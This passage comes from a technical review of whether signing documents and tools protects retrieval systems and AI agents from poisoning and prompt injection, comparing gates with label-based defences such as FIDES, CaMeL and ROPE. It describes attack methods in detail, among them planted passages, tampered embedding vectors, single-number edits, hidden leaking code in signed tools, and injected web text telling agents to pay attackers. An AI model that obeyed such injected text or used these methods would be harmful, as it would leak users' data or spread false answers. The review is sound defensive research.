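This is far worse than the 8 to 11 percent that Patil measured for attackers with valid keys, probably because the number of planted passages differed. The Raspberry Pi assistant received three passages per question, on average 2.9 of them from the attacker. So neither result predicts how often a real compromised signer would succeed. But the 30 questions show that the correct answer may disappear completely when such a signer can add several passages on one subject.

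An attacker may need fewer than five planted passages. In *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026), a study of RAG poisoning, one planted passage alone was enough in 17 of the 27 successful cases the researchers analysed.

Checks on content might catch what a signature check cannot, but their value depends on what they compare. The Raspberry Pi assistant could withhold an answer when the best passage matched the question poorly. This did not help because the planted passages repeated the question and so matched it very well. The researchers then checked whether the retrieved passages supported the answer. This reduced the attacker's successes only from 14 to 13, because the attacker had written the planted passages to support the false answer.

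Patil's content check compares each new document with trusted documents already in the collection. It stopped every attack in the table above, even with the signing layer switched off, so the experiment provides no evidence that signatures add protection while this check is working. Patil argues for keeping signatures because a content check offers no guarantee, and one result supports this. The check relies on the existing collection being clean. When Patil poisoned 5 percent of the collection beforehand, attacks on the full system succeeded 5.7 percent of the time, rising to 12.9 percent with 10 percent poisoned.

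A simpler attack also got past the full system. An insider changed one number in each of 20 documents already in the collection, such as the year 1788 to 1789. These attacks succeeded 17.5 percent of the time, although the paper's headline attack success rate is zero. Patil reports the failure and explains that the content checks run only on new documents. The checks might have missed the edits anyway, because the one for contradictions flags a new document when its similarity to a trusted one is between 0.55 and 0.92, and the edited documents averaged 0.9964 similarity to the originals.

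Patil proposes storing a hash of every document and checking it later, which would reveal a change to the stored copy. But because agencies issue corrections, an insider with a valid key could submit an altered document as a corrected version, and the office would expect its hash to be different.

Software that compares meaning also has trouble with such small changes. In *Signed but Steerable*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) tried to detect updates that quietly changed one fact, using a model trained to recognise contradictions. The model scored 0.18 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It tended to treat the altered version as agreeing with the original because almost all the words were the same.

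### Signed text with misleading search data

*Signed but Steerable* is mainly about an attack in which all the text is harmless. In most RAG systems, an embedding model converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow. Passages on similar subjects get arrows that point in similar directions. The search component converts the question in the same way and retrieves the passages whose arrows are closest to the question's.

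Computing the vectors for 950 passages took the Raspberry Pi almost 29 minutes, so publishers often ship precomputed vectors. The publisher's signature then covers both the text and the vectors, but it does not show that the vectors were computed from that text. Someone who controls the publishing process can attach a misleading vector to a harmless passage, and the search component will retrieve the passage for unrelated questions.

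Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested this with 100 questions that the assistant's collection could answer. They added one editorial note saying that the requested information was not in the collection. A human reviewer might well approve such a note, and the search component would rarely retrieve it if it had its proper vector. To catch misleading vectors, the device computed its own vectors and rejected any that differed from them by more than a set angle.

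| Permitted difference | Note reached the model | Correct answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 75% | 13% |
| 2.6 degrees | 2% | 74% | 13% |
| 25.3 degrees | 94% | 39% | 50% |

The researchers set the looser limit at 25.3 degrees so that it would accept nearly all vectors honestly computed with rounded numbers. Small devices often run embedding models this way to save time, and rounding changes the vectors. With no vector check, the note reached the model for every question.

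They also worked out how much any given limit concedes. Let *m* be the angle by which the correct passage beats its closest competitor for some question, and let *α* be the difference that the check permits. An attacker can turn the competitor's vector towards the question by up to *α*, so the competitor wins whenever

*m* < *α*

The share of questions at risk is therefore the share with a margin smaller than the limit, which an operator can measure without carrying out an attack. The margins were small, with a median on the main set of questions of 5.2 degrees for one embedding model and 7.4 for another. A limit of 2.6 degrees left 25 and 17 percent of questions at risk, respectively, and a limit of 25.3 degrees left nearly all at risk. These figures apply to an attacker who knows the exact question and only needs to promote the closest wrong passage. Promoting one fixed note on another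 subject is harder, so the stricter limit almost always kept it out.

To fix this, the device can compute the vectors itself from the signed text and discard the ones it received. This took the Raspberry Pi about a minute with a smaller embedding model. Large vector databases store compressed codes instead of full vectors, so the researchers propose recomputing the codes, comparing them with the stored ones, and keeping the recomputed ones. In their test on a database of 57,638 documents, this caught all 60 vectors they had tampered with, all of which had passed a check that accepts vectors within a permitted angle.

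A tax office that downloads GPO's PDFs and builds its own search index already follows this advice. The attack becomes possible if the office instead buys a collection that comes with an index, even if the seller has signed the whole package.

### A manifest that covered only some of the text

Some systems also have a language model write summaries of the documents, and these summaries can carry hostile text past a gate. The master's thesis *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) studied one such system, LightRAG. Like other RAG systems, LightRAG splits documents into passages, but it also has a language model extract the people, things and rules the documents mention and write short descriptions of how they are connected. When a user asks a question, both passages and descriptions can go into the context.

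He loaded the system with UK building regulations and wrote 150 questions about them, for example on the minimum width of an escape stair. The defence used a manifest of approved files and their hashes instead of signatures. The manifest had a similar purpose, because passages from files outside it ranked too low to reach the model.

In tests by He, planted documents made false claims about when a rule applied. With the defence, the attack success rate fell from 15.7 to 2.3 percent, and the share of correct answers to the targeted questions rose from 42 to 86 percent. In one defended run that He examined closely, none of the 2,876 passages that reached the model came from the 360 planted documents.

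The few attacks that still succeeded did so without any planted passage. For two such questions, He recorded everything in the context and found the false claim among the descriptions. LightRAG had generated these when it first indexed the planted documents, before the filter was applied, and had not recorded which document each description came from. A gate that checks documents before they enter the collection, like Patil's, would have kept the planted documents out of the index and so out of the descriptions.

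He then tested the filter on a genuine amendment to the fire safety rules that was not yet on the manifest. The filter did not check content, so it treated the amendment exactly as it treated the poison. The assistant still answered 17 of 20 questions about the amendment correctly, compared with 16 when the amendment was on the manifest and 3 when it was absent from the collection. Like the poison, the amendment had leaked through the descriptions, which the filter did not cover. Its wording appeared in the descriptions for 14 of the 16 questions that He could check. If the filter had covered the descriptions too, the assistant would presumably have lost most of those correct answers.

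Signatures could handle this case better than a manifest of hashes. A manifest covers only particular files, so every new amendment starts out unapproved. A list of trusted keys also covers files that a signer publishes later. If the UK government signed its amendments, a gate could admit a genuine one the day it appeared and reject an outsider's imitation. It would also admit an imitation from anyone who had obtained the government's signing key.

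Such an imitation could do a lot of damage. In three further cases, with no defence in place, He planted a notice of an invented 2026 amendment. All 18 answers presented the false value as the replacement for the real one. The automatic scoring marked many of these answers correct because they still mentioned the real value, though only as the old rule.

### Signed tools with hidden code

A publisher's signature on a tool covers both the tool's program and the description that the model reads. Many systems also use key pinning, in which the user's software records the publisher's key at installation and accepts later versions only if the same key signed them. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) tested what these protections achieve when the signed program is hostile.

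Researchers built tools for the Model Context Protocol that did their advertised jobs but also contained hidden code to leak data. They put random marker strings in confidential documents, then watched for those strings at the servers that received the tools' requests. In the first comparison, they ran four hostile tools three times each with signature checks and key pinning on. Three leaked data in every trial. The fourth sent nothing in that setup but leaked data in other tests.

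One of the leaking tools reads text from scanned documents. It kept a salary sheet from an earlier task. When the agent later used it to process an invoice, the tool added the salary sheet to the request it sent to its usual text-recognition service. Meta's MCPGuard-Dynamic, which controls where tools may send data, blocked another tool's direct transfer to an unlisted server. But it let the salary sheet through in every trial because the text-recognition service was an approved destination.

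In a larger set of 153 runs with signature checks and key pinning, 114 leaked data. In six of these, the agent itself passed on the data and would have done so with the honest version of the tool. The hidden code caused the other 108 leaks, which is 71 percent of all runs. The researchers wrote the hostile tools themselves, so this figure applies only to their designs. One tool differed from its honest version only in relying on a compromised update to a component, and it leaked data in all three of its runs. An honest publisher could have signed that update without knowing what was in it.

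Testing a tool before signing it offers limited protection. Aun and colleagues tested 52 signed releases that contained hidden code. After they disguised the code, an automatic scan flagged one release. A short trial with decoy data flagged 28 and missed the other 24, including some that waited before acting.

The researchers' own defence leaves the hostile code in place but limits the data it can reach. Each time the agent calls a tool, the system starts a fresh copy of the tool, gives it only the information its destination is allowed to see, and then deletes the copy. The researchers detected no leaks in 153 runs. Like information-flow labels, this defence restricts where data can go regardless of who signed the software.

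Signing failed to prevent these leaks, but they are not prompt injections, because the hidden code takes the data without influencing the model. In a separate test where a language model chose which tools to call, the agent completed all seven of its tasks while the hostile tools leaked data, so a user would have seen nothing wrong. Aun and colleagues leave it to other defences to stop injected instructions that involve no hidden code.

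### False answers and obeyed orders

Most of these experiments measured false answers or leaked data, so they provide little evidence on how often a model obeys an order from a signed source. For example, a signed tax notice could contain a false deduction or an order to email taxpayers' files to a stranger, but only the order tests whether the assistant obeys injected instructions.

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) reports tests in which models wrote compliance paperwork from documents containing hostile text. It does not mention signatures in describing these tests. The attacks succeeded 57 percent of the time on average. Those that aimed to put false information into the paperwork succeeded most often. Those that tried to extract confidential information succeeded 58 percent of the time, and those that tried to override the model's instructions succeeded 37 percent of the time.

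This gap may widen as AI progresses. Newer models' resistance to injected orders may not help against a false figure in a tax notice, because the figure does not look like an order. A more capable model might notice that the figure conflicts with other documents, but if the signed notice is the only source, the model has no reason to doubt the figure.

The editorial note in *Signed but Steerable* comes closer to testing obedience, because the researchers describe it as containing an instruction. It raised refusals from 13 to 50 percent. But the note also stated that the information was unavailable, so the test cannot distinguish models that followed the instruction from models that accepted the statement as true. Refusing to answer is also a much milder action than sending an email or deleting a record.

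Refusals also distort measurements of attack success. Researchers usually count an attack as successful only if the model gives the attacker's answer, so refusing to answer lowers the attack success rate. By that measure, the poisoned pack succeeded on 47 percent of questions, even though the assistant no longer answered any of them correctly. The same effect appeared when He combined the manifest with two other checks, one of which withheld any answer it could not confirm. The attack success rate fell to zero, but the assistant answered only 17 percent of the targeted questions correctly, compared with 42 percent with no defence.

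*Signed but Not Safe* (2026) contains the most direct test of signing against injected instructions. It studies systems in which a coordinating agent reads a request, extracts the requirements, signs them and passes them to the other agents. The researchers added one hostile line to the material the coordinator read before signing. The line withdrew a requirement, rewrote it, or told the coordinator to leave it out.

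The share of tasks in which the system went ahead unsafely rose from 14.6 percent to 37.5 percent with signed requirements and to 41.7 percent without signatures. Each version ran on 48 tasks, so they differed by two tasks in the end, too few to show that signing helped. The researchers had predicted before the test that it would not help, because the coordinator signs the requirements after the hostile line has changed them. The tax office would have the same problem if its assistant summarised each taxpayer's email and the office then signed the summary.

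That experiment used Qwen3-8B, a small model, and both Raspberry Pi studies tested their attacks on an even smaller one. A leading model might resist the hostile line more often. The order also came from an unsigned source and influenced the agent that did the signing, which differs from the case that matters most for signature-gated retrieval. None of these experiments measured how often an agent with email or file access carries out an order in a validly signed document.

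Such a test would also need to vary what the model is told about the signature. In Patil's design, the model is told how far to trust each passage, and a model might obey an order more readily when software has labelled its source as authoritative. Ye and colleagues found that how text sounds influences models more than its label does, which suggests the effect could be small, but these experiments did not measure it.

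## Tests of systems that use provenance to limit what an agent may do

A signature gate has no further effect once a document is in the context. If a hostile order gets through, only the model's own judgement can prevent it from using the office's email tool to carry out that order. Several research groups have therefore built systems that add a later check. These systems let an agent read material from almost anyone, label each item by its source, and use the labels to limit what the agent may do next. The tax assistant could then use a public comment in an answer, but software outside the model would block any email that the comment might have caused.

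This approach is called information-flow control. Dorothy Denning published a mathematical model of it for conventional computer systems in 1976.

### How labels spread in FIDES

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a system they built at Microsoft. It gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label can list the people who may read the data. When the software combines two pieces of data, the stricter label wins, much as the lowest trust score does in Patil's design:

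trusted + untrusted = untrusted

readers {A, B, C} + readers {B, C, D} = readers {B, C}

Suppose an officer at the tax office asks the assistant to answer a taxpayer's question about home-office deductions. With labels alone, the task would go like this:

1. The officer's request is trusted, so the context starts out trusted.
2. The assistant searches the collection and gets back a public comment labelled untrusted. The whole context becomes untrusted.
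3. The model proposes to send an email. The software can't tell which words in the context led to this proposal, so it labels the proposal untrusted as well.
4. Before the email tool runs, the software checks the labels against two rules. The first allows actions with consequences only if they are trusted. The second allows data to go only to people on its list of readers.

If the comment contains an order to send out taxpayers' files, the order fails at the fourth step, but the legitimate reply to the taxpayer fails there too.

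FIDES gets around this by hiding untrusted text from the planning model. It stores the comment in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. If someone needs a summary of the comment, a second model with no tools writes one, which FIDES also stores in a variable. The planning model can then request an email to the taxpayer containing the summary, which it has never read. The address and the decision to send the email are trusted, and the operator can choose to allow an untrusted body. A hostile comment could still corrupt the summary, but it could not change where the email goes.

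Sometimes the planning model needs information from untrusted text, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. FIDES can have a second model read the text and limit its answer to yes or no. An attacker might cause the wrong answer, but can't use it to pass an instruction to the planning model.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded when there was no defence, and by the researchers' own count none succeeded when the label rules were switched on. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successes against FIDES, which the researchers discounted after inspecting them. They discounted, among other things, attacks that changed the text of a message without changing the agent's actions.

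The rules also stopped a lot of legitimate work. These are the percentages of tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking:

| System | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no label rules | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Ordinary agent with label rules | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES with label rules | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

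Hiding text in variables recovered about 8 percentage points on average. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, the advantage grew to 16 points because o1 was better at using the variables. Both models are now old, and current ones would probably complete more tasks. But better models won't remove all the failures, because the rules are meant to block some of the tasks. In many of the banking tasks, the user asks the agent to follow instructions in a file, and FIDES blocks payments that result from the contents of an untrusted file.

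The experiment did not test what happens when a label is wrong. The researchers marked a data field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so all the hostile text had the correct label from the start.

Somebody has to assign the labels. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced an experimental version of FIDES for developers, who write the labels into the code of each tool. In its example, an agent tries to follow instructions in a malicious bug report to read a file of secrets and post them in a public comment. The software lets the agent read the file, but then marks the context as private and blocks the comment. However, if a developer forgets to label a tool, the software treats everything the tool returns as trusted and public.

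### Deciding on the actions before reading anything

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, goes further in separating the plan from the data. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, explain the design. A model reads the user's request and writes a complete computer program for the task before the agent reads any untrusted text. For the officer's request, the program might be:

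```
rule  = collection.search("home-office deduction")
reply = LLM("answer the question from this text", rule)
email.send(reply, taxpayer_address)
```

Ordinary software then runs the program. The model called in the second line can process text but has no tools, so an instruction in a retrieved comment cannot add a fourth line that sends a file to a stranger. CaMeL also records the source of each value as the program runs, so a policy can keep values from the wrong source out of sensitive tools. But the comment can still change what the reply says, because the model in the second line reads it.

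CaMeL is an example of one of six patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend. All six follow the principle that untrusted text, once an agent has read it, must not be able to trigger a harmful action.

| Pattern | How it restricts the agent | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
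| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before reading | Change what goes into a call, such as an email's wording |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools examines each document and returns a restricted answer | Get its own document misclassified |
| Dual LLM | The model with tools handles variable names, and a model without tools reads the text | Corrupt the value in a variable |
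| Code, then execute | The model writes a program before reading | Change the data the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the first step, such as a database query |

The researchers doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current kinds of language model. Their patterns make agents more secure by making them somewhat less general.

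In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) worked out when restrictions like these are enough to prevent leaks. Dongol compares an agent with a hypothetical copy that has the same plan and restrictions, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The agent is secure if an attacker can learn nothing more from it than from the copy. This definition allows for intended disclosures. For example, if an assistant sends its owner's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, an attacker who gets the calendar through an injection has learned nothing extra.

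In a computer-checked proof, Dongol shows that an agent with a fixed plan meets this standard if software permanently removes every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text. If the agent reads a hostile email and then a secret before losing its email tool, the injection can make it send the secret. The proof assumes that each injected order causes a single tool call and that when the model obeys does not depend on the secrets. It covers leaks but not other harm, such as deleting a file.

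An assistant that has lost its email tool can't reply to a taxpayer, so an operator may prefer to have a person approve each message. Dongol shows that this can also fail if an approval permits the next email regardless of its contents, because an injected instruction can then use the approval to send private data. When the person approves the exact text, the attacker can learn only a little, from the timing of messages.

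The proof also assumes that attackers control only the untrusted text. If someone signs a hostile notice with a stolen GPO key and the office treats GPO as trusted, the agent loses no tools when it reads the notice, and the theorem gives no protection.

### Checking where each value came from

A plan made in advance works badly when the agent can't know the steps until it has read something. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) leaves the plan open and checks the values that go into each action, such as an email address or a bank account number.

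Before the agent starts, a language model called the router reads the user's request and chooses a rule for each sensitive value, such as an address. A strict rule accepts an address only if it appears in the request. A looser one also accepts addresses from a source the user named, such as "Alice's email", or from the user's own records. When the agent proposes an action, ordinary software looks for the exact value in text from a permitted source and blocks the action if it isn't there. This check doesn't use a model, so rewording the injection cannot change the result for a given value.

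ROPE accepts a named source only if the platform can authenticate it, for example through a signed email. Authentication alone is not enough, because, as Ma and colleagues note, an advertisement can have a valid signature even though the user never asked for it. ROPE therefore separates whether someone said something from whether they have authority over it, a distinction Burrows and colleagues made in their logic, and it derives that authority from the user's request.

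The researchers tested ROPE on AgentDyn, a harder successor to AgentDojo. AgentDyn has 60 tasks and 560 attack cases, and its tasks often require an agent to change its plan as it learns more. They compared ROPE with eleven other defences, including CaMeL and DRIFT but not FIDES. DRIFT checks actions against a plan inferred from the user's request.

| Defence | GPT-4o: tasks completed | GPT-4o: attack success | Qwen3-235B: tasks completed | Qwen3-235B: attack success |
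|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.4% | 65.0% | 61.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% | 31.7% | 7.1% |
| ROPE | 45.0% | 0.3% | 45.0% | 0.2% |

The task figures come from runs without attacks. CaMeL completed none of the tasks, probably because a program written in advance does not suit tasks that need replanning. A competing team ran that test, and the result does not mean that CaMeL fails on simpler tasks. Attacks on undefended agents also succeeded much more often than vendors report for the newest models, so ROPE would have fewer successful attacks to prevent with those models.

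On AgentDojo, attacks on ROPE succeeded between 3.7 and 4.6 percent of the time, depending on the model. These rates aren't directly comparable with FIDES's rate of zero, because the two teams tested different models and counted successes differently.

Across both benchmarks and all the models, 51 attacks got past ROPE. Of these, 23 succeeded because ROPE checks only tool calls, and the harm was in what the agent told the user, such as a recommendation for the attacker's hotel. In another 21, the agent sent hostile text to a recipient the user had chosen. In the other seven, the user had asked the agent to take a sensitive value from text that an attacker could write.

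ROPE also blocked legitimate actions for the same reason. One user asked an agent to pay an electricity bill, and the supplier's account number appeared only in the bill. ROPE blocked the payment because anyone could have written the bill. Of the 96 failed tasks in which ROPE had blocked something, 83 failed because the value the agent needed appeared only in text that anyone could have written.

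Ma and colleagues assume that nobody can forge an authenticated identity, and they did not test an attacker who had taken over a named source's account. In their closest experiment, they replaced the router with a policy that accepted any value from anywhere in the agent's surroundings. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate rose from 0.3 to 30.6 percent, compared with 49.6 percent for an agent with no defence. Trusting every source is more extreme than trusting one bad signer, but the result shows how much of the protection depends on which sources the software trusts.

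### Authenticated prompts

Rajagopalan and Rao's system signs the agent's own instructions and uses the signatures to carry limits from one step to the next. Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, whose platform the system extends, so the claims come partly from a vendor.

The user's request becomes the root prompt, and the system attaches a policy listing the allowed resources *A*, the denied resources *D* and constraints such as "read only". When the agent breaks the request into smaller tasks, such as "search for the home-office deduction", each task becomes a child prompt. Each child prompt includes the text, identifier and signature of its parent and of the root, so a checkpoint can verify the child's origin and compare the child with the user's original request.

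The child's policy combines its parent's policy with those of the tool and the organisation:

*A*(child) = *A*(parent) ∩ *A*(tool) ∩ *A*(organisation)

*D*(child) = *D*(parent) ∪ *D*(tool) ∪ *D*(organisation)

The first line allows a resource only if all three policies allow it. The second denies a resource if any of them does. The tightest constraint also wins. The agent then signs the result:

σ = Sign(agent's key, H(text ‖ identifier ‖ parent ‖ policy ‖ metadata))

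Before a tool runs, a checkpoint verifies the signature and independently looks up the tool's and the organisation's policies. It blocks the action if any check fails.

Signing also protects the agent's record of earlier steps, which the system calls authenticated context. After each step, it computes a new hash from the previous hash, the signature on the agent's request and the tool's result:

*H*ₙ₊₁ = SHA256(*H*ₙ ‖ σ ‖ result)

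If an attacker later changes one of the results, the hashes no longer match. Each request also includes a sequence number, so an attacker can't replay an old one. But the chain doesn't protect against text that was already hostile when it arrived, such as a stranger's message returned by the email reader.

Four theorems describe what the policies guarantee:

1. A child prompt never has more permissions than its parent.
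2. If the policy denies a resource at one step, every later step denies it too.
3. A chain of child prompts cannot exceed a set length.
4. If the root policy denies a resource, no later prompt can access it.

The first two theorems follow from the set operations above, the third from a length check, and the fourth from the second. They hold however the attacker words an injection, so they help against both outsiders and approved signers. But they limit only what the agent may do, not what it chooses to do within those limits. If the tax office's root policy lets the assistant open any taxpayer's file and send email to any address, the assistant could follow an injected order to do both, and all four theorems would still hold. Rajagopalan and Rao acknowledge this problem and call writing the policies their biggest limitation.

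They also report "100% detection" with no false alarms in tests covering six categories of attack, which they call exhaustive. The 24 attack variants they list include hostile documents, disguised file names, altered histories and replayed requests. None of the variants involves an attacker who holds a valid signing key or controls an approved signer.

The cryptography also accounts for only part of the headline result. Five of the variants reword a forbidden request so that it sounds harmless. To catch these, the system uses language models to compare the proposed action with the user's original request, and one defence blocks the action if two of three models reject it. The signatures ensure that the models see the real request, but the models can still judge wrongly.

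Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Authenticated Workflows*, assume that an attacker may take over part of the system and obtain that part's private key. They argue that the attacker could then do only what the policy permits that part to do. This seems right, but an attacker with a stolen agent key could sign a new root prompt that left out the user's own restrictions. The checkpoint would still apply the tool's and the organisation's policies because it fetches them independently.

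The experiments did not test this argument directly. The reported 100 percent success covers 174 cases, made by running 18 attack variants with different software. The 11 attack patterns include stolen access tokens and hostile tools, but not a stolen signing key. In the policy language, a missing policy adds no restrictions, which is much like the default in Microsoft's release.

### One order, two senders

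Two attacks on the tax office's assistant illustrate the difference between a gate and a label. In both, the officer has asked the assistant to answer a taxpayer's question about home-office deductions, and a document in the collection contains an order to send the taxpayer's file to an outside address. In the first attack, an outsider has put the order in a public comment. In the second, someone has stolen GPO's key and used it to sign a fake notice containing the order.

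A plain gate blocks the comment, along with any useful information in it, but lets the fake notice through. If the model then follows the order, the gate does not stop the email.

A system that labels text by provenance can admit the comment as untrusted. The model might obey the comment, but the email tool blocks actions based on untrusted text. The fake notice is labeled trusted because the office trusts GPO's key. The context therefore stays trusted, and the rule that blocked the outsider allows the email. The integrity check fails because it relies on a wrongly trusted label, much as the gate failed by relying on a wrongly trusted key.

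The other limits on the agent can still stop the file from leaving:

| Protection | Order in a public comment | Same order under GPO's stolen key |
|---|---|---|
| Plain signature gate | The model never sees it | The model sees it, and the gate does not limit what follows |
| Integrity labels alone | The software refuses the email | The software allows the email |
| Limits on who may read the file | The outside address is not a permitted reader | The outside address is not a permitted reader |
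| Program written in advance | No line sends the file | No line sends the file |
| Address must come from the request or office records | The software refuses the address | The software refuses the address |

The last three rows do not depend on who signed the notice, provided the attacker hasn't also changed the office's records. These outcomes follow from each design's rules, and none of the experiments above tested them with a stolen key.

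An operator can also choose to run without this protection. Costa and colleagues describe a version of FIDES that enforces the integrity rule without the limit on readers. It lets a trusted context release confidential data, on the assumption that the release was intentional. That assumption fails when someone has stolen a trusted signer's key. Limits on readers also don't stop orders that involve no disclosure, such as a fake notice telling the assistant to mark a tax debt as paid. To stop that, the office would have to make the tool for changing records unavailable in tasks that only answer questions.

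None of these limits corrects a false fact. If the fake notice gives the wrong deduction, the assistant can include it in a reply sent to the right taxpayer through an approved tool. A plain gate at least keeps outsiders' false figures from reaching the model. An agent that reads public comments as untrusted text may repeat them, even though it can't act on orders in them. The label designs also assume that the tools are trustworthy, so they don't rule out leaks through hidden code in a signed tool.

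### What signatures add to labels

Signatures can be a more reliable basis for labeling text than the name of the tool that fetched it. The tax office's search tool might return a GPO notice and a public comment together. If the developer gave everything from that tool one label, the software would trust both or neither. If the software checked signatures, it could label each document separately, and an outsider could not get the better label by imitating GPO's style.

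In one AgentDojo task, FIDES failed to find the correct password-reset link because it could not distinguish trusted senders from untrusted ones. Verified sender identities might have helped. ROPE could have accepted the account number on the electricity bill if the company had signed the bill and the user had named the company as a source. Ma and colleagues suggest that platforms could verify signatures on content, making more sources usable. Agents could then complete more tasks without trusting text from strangers.

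A valid signature still should not let a text influence everything the agent does. FIDES can apply different rules to an email's recipient and its body, and ROPE sets a rule for each sensitive value. The tax office could likewise let a notice with a valid GPO signature supply a deduction amount, but always require the recipient's address to come from the officer's request or the taxpayer's record. Someone who stole GPO's key could then make the assistant give a wrong figure, but could not choose who received the file.

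## Whether a signature check would have stopped known prompt injection incidents

The tax office example is invented, but researchers and attackers repeatedly got hostile text and code into real agents in 2025 and 2026. The table lists eleven published cases and what a signature gate would have done in each. In several, the signer would have been npm, the public registry from which developers download JavaScript packages.

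| Group | Case | Source of the hostile text or code | Who could have signed it | Result at a gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open web | Fake Python documentation, 2026 | A scammer's website | The scammer | Rejected |
| Open web | Fake DeBank site, 2026 | An impostor's website | The impostor | Rejected |
| Carried text | GitHub issue, May 2025 | A stranger's bug report | GitHub or the stranger | Admitted if GitHub's signature is enough |
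| Carried text | EchoLeak, June 2025 | An outsider's email | The recipient's mail system or the sender's | Admitted if the recipient's system signs incoming mail |
| Carried text | Comet browser, August 2025 | A comment on Reddit | Reddit or the commenter | Admitted if Reddit's signature is enough |
| Release | Amazon Q extension, July 2025 | Amazon's own release | Amazon or Microsoft's marketplace | Admitted |
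| Release | Nx packages, August 2025 | Versions published with a stolen token | npm | Admitted, unless the gate requires proof that Nx built them |
| Release | postmark-mcp, September 2025 | A package using another company's name | npm | Admitted, unless the gate requires that company's signature |
| Release | Cline, February 2026 | A version published with a stolen token | npm | Admitted, unless the gate requires proof that Cline built it |
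| Release | Trivy extension, February 2026 | Versions published from a hijacked project | The project's publishing system | Admitted |
| Release | Claude Code extension in Cursor, October 2026 | A fake copy on a marketplace's server | No approved signer | Rejected, if the user's software requires Anthropic's signature |

These cases are not a random sample, so we can't estimate how much protection a gate offers by counting the cases it would have rejected. Researchers publish the demonstrations that worked. Anyone can inspect a hostile package on a public registry, but a company whose assistant leaks an email may never notice, or may not disclose it.

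The mix of known incidents also depends on where people look. Mario Vuksan, whose company ReversingLabs sells software supply-chain security, wrote in *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads* (2026) that nearly all of the year's agent incidents came through the software supply chain. Scans of the web have found thousands of injections that involve no software release.

### Text on the open web

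*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns that the security firm Zscaler found on live websites. In one, attackers built a fake documentation page for a Python library. It contained hidden text with instructions for coding agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence key and sending the payment to the attackers' cryptocurrency wallet. In the other, a site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden text with instructions for agents to treat the site as the authoritative DeBank.

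Zscaler sent its own agent to the sites, running it with 26 models. Four of them made the payment. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the fake DeBank as genuine when they had no trusted reference for the real one, but no model did when Zscaler supplied the real site for comparison.

Both groups of attackers could have signed their pages, but no sensible operator would have approved their keys. In the DeBank case, a gate would also have given the two models a reliable way to tell the real company from an imitation, which they lacked. But the gate would have stopped a coding agent from reading genuine Python documentation that its authors had not signed.

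*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya et al., 2026) measured how common injected instructions are on the web. The researchers searched the pages at 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 known injection phrases. More than half of the matches were harmless, often because the page was an article or tutorial about prompt injection. After excluding the harmless matches, the researchers found 12,075 injections on 285 of 24.8 million sites, or about one site in 87,000. The true number must be higher, because a search for known phrases misses injections with new wording.

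The researchers also sorted the injections by who had written them:

| Who wrote the text | Injections | Pages | Sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 | 7,491 | 179 |
| A third party posting on a platform, for example a job advertisement | 2,124 | 2,058 | 25 |
| A user leaving a comment | 220 | 127 | 81 |

Four out of five injections came from the people who ran the site where they appeared. A gate with a short list of approved publishers would exclude nearly all of these sites. But if one of them were on the list, its signature would cover the injection along with everything else on the page.

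An honest publisher whose systems nobody had broken into could still sign a page containing an injection. Khodayari and colleagues counted 15,387 injections after adding results from two other search services. Of these, 4,093 were attempts to protect personal data or copyright, and 3,096 were meant to expose AI bots, for instance by asking any AI that filled in a form to include a particular word. Only 13 tried to extract secrets. A newspaper on the approved list might reasonably put a copyright instruction on its pages. If an assistant obeyed it, that would still be a prompt injection, even though the newspaper's signature was valid.

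A gate also has to check everything that reaches the model. More than half of the site operators' injections were in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends before a page, which browsers don't display. If a publisher signs only the page's text but the agent's software also passes the headers to the model, the check won't catch these injections. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026), a study for the security company Signals Corps, examined the headers of 217 million responses from a later crawl and found injection attempts on 30 sites, including pranks on 22 of them.

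Andrews also planted test headers for three Claude models running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. By default, the models noticed the headers and did not act on them. When the user's request told them to follow the site's directions, they obeyed in seven of nine runs. The test was small, but it suggests that a model can follow instructions it would otherwise ignore when its user vouches for the source. An operator who tells a model to trust everything that passes the signature check might have the same effect.

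Most injections now on the web would probably fail against an ordinary agent. Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise web pages containing such injections. Smaller models followed the injected instructions up to 8 percent of the time when software had reduced the page to plain text, and compliance fell to 0.2 to 1.1 percent when the page kept its structure.

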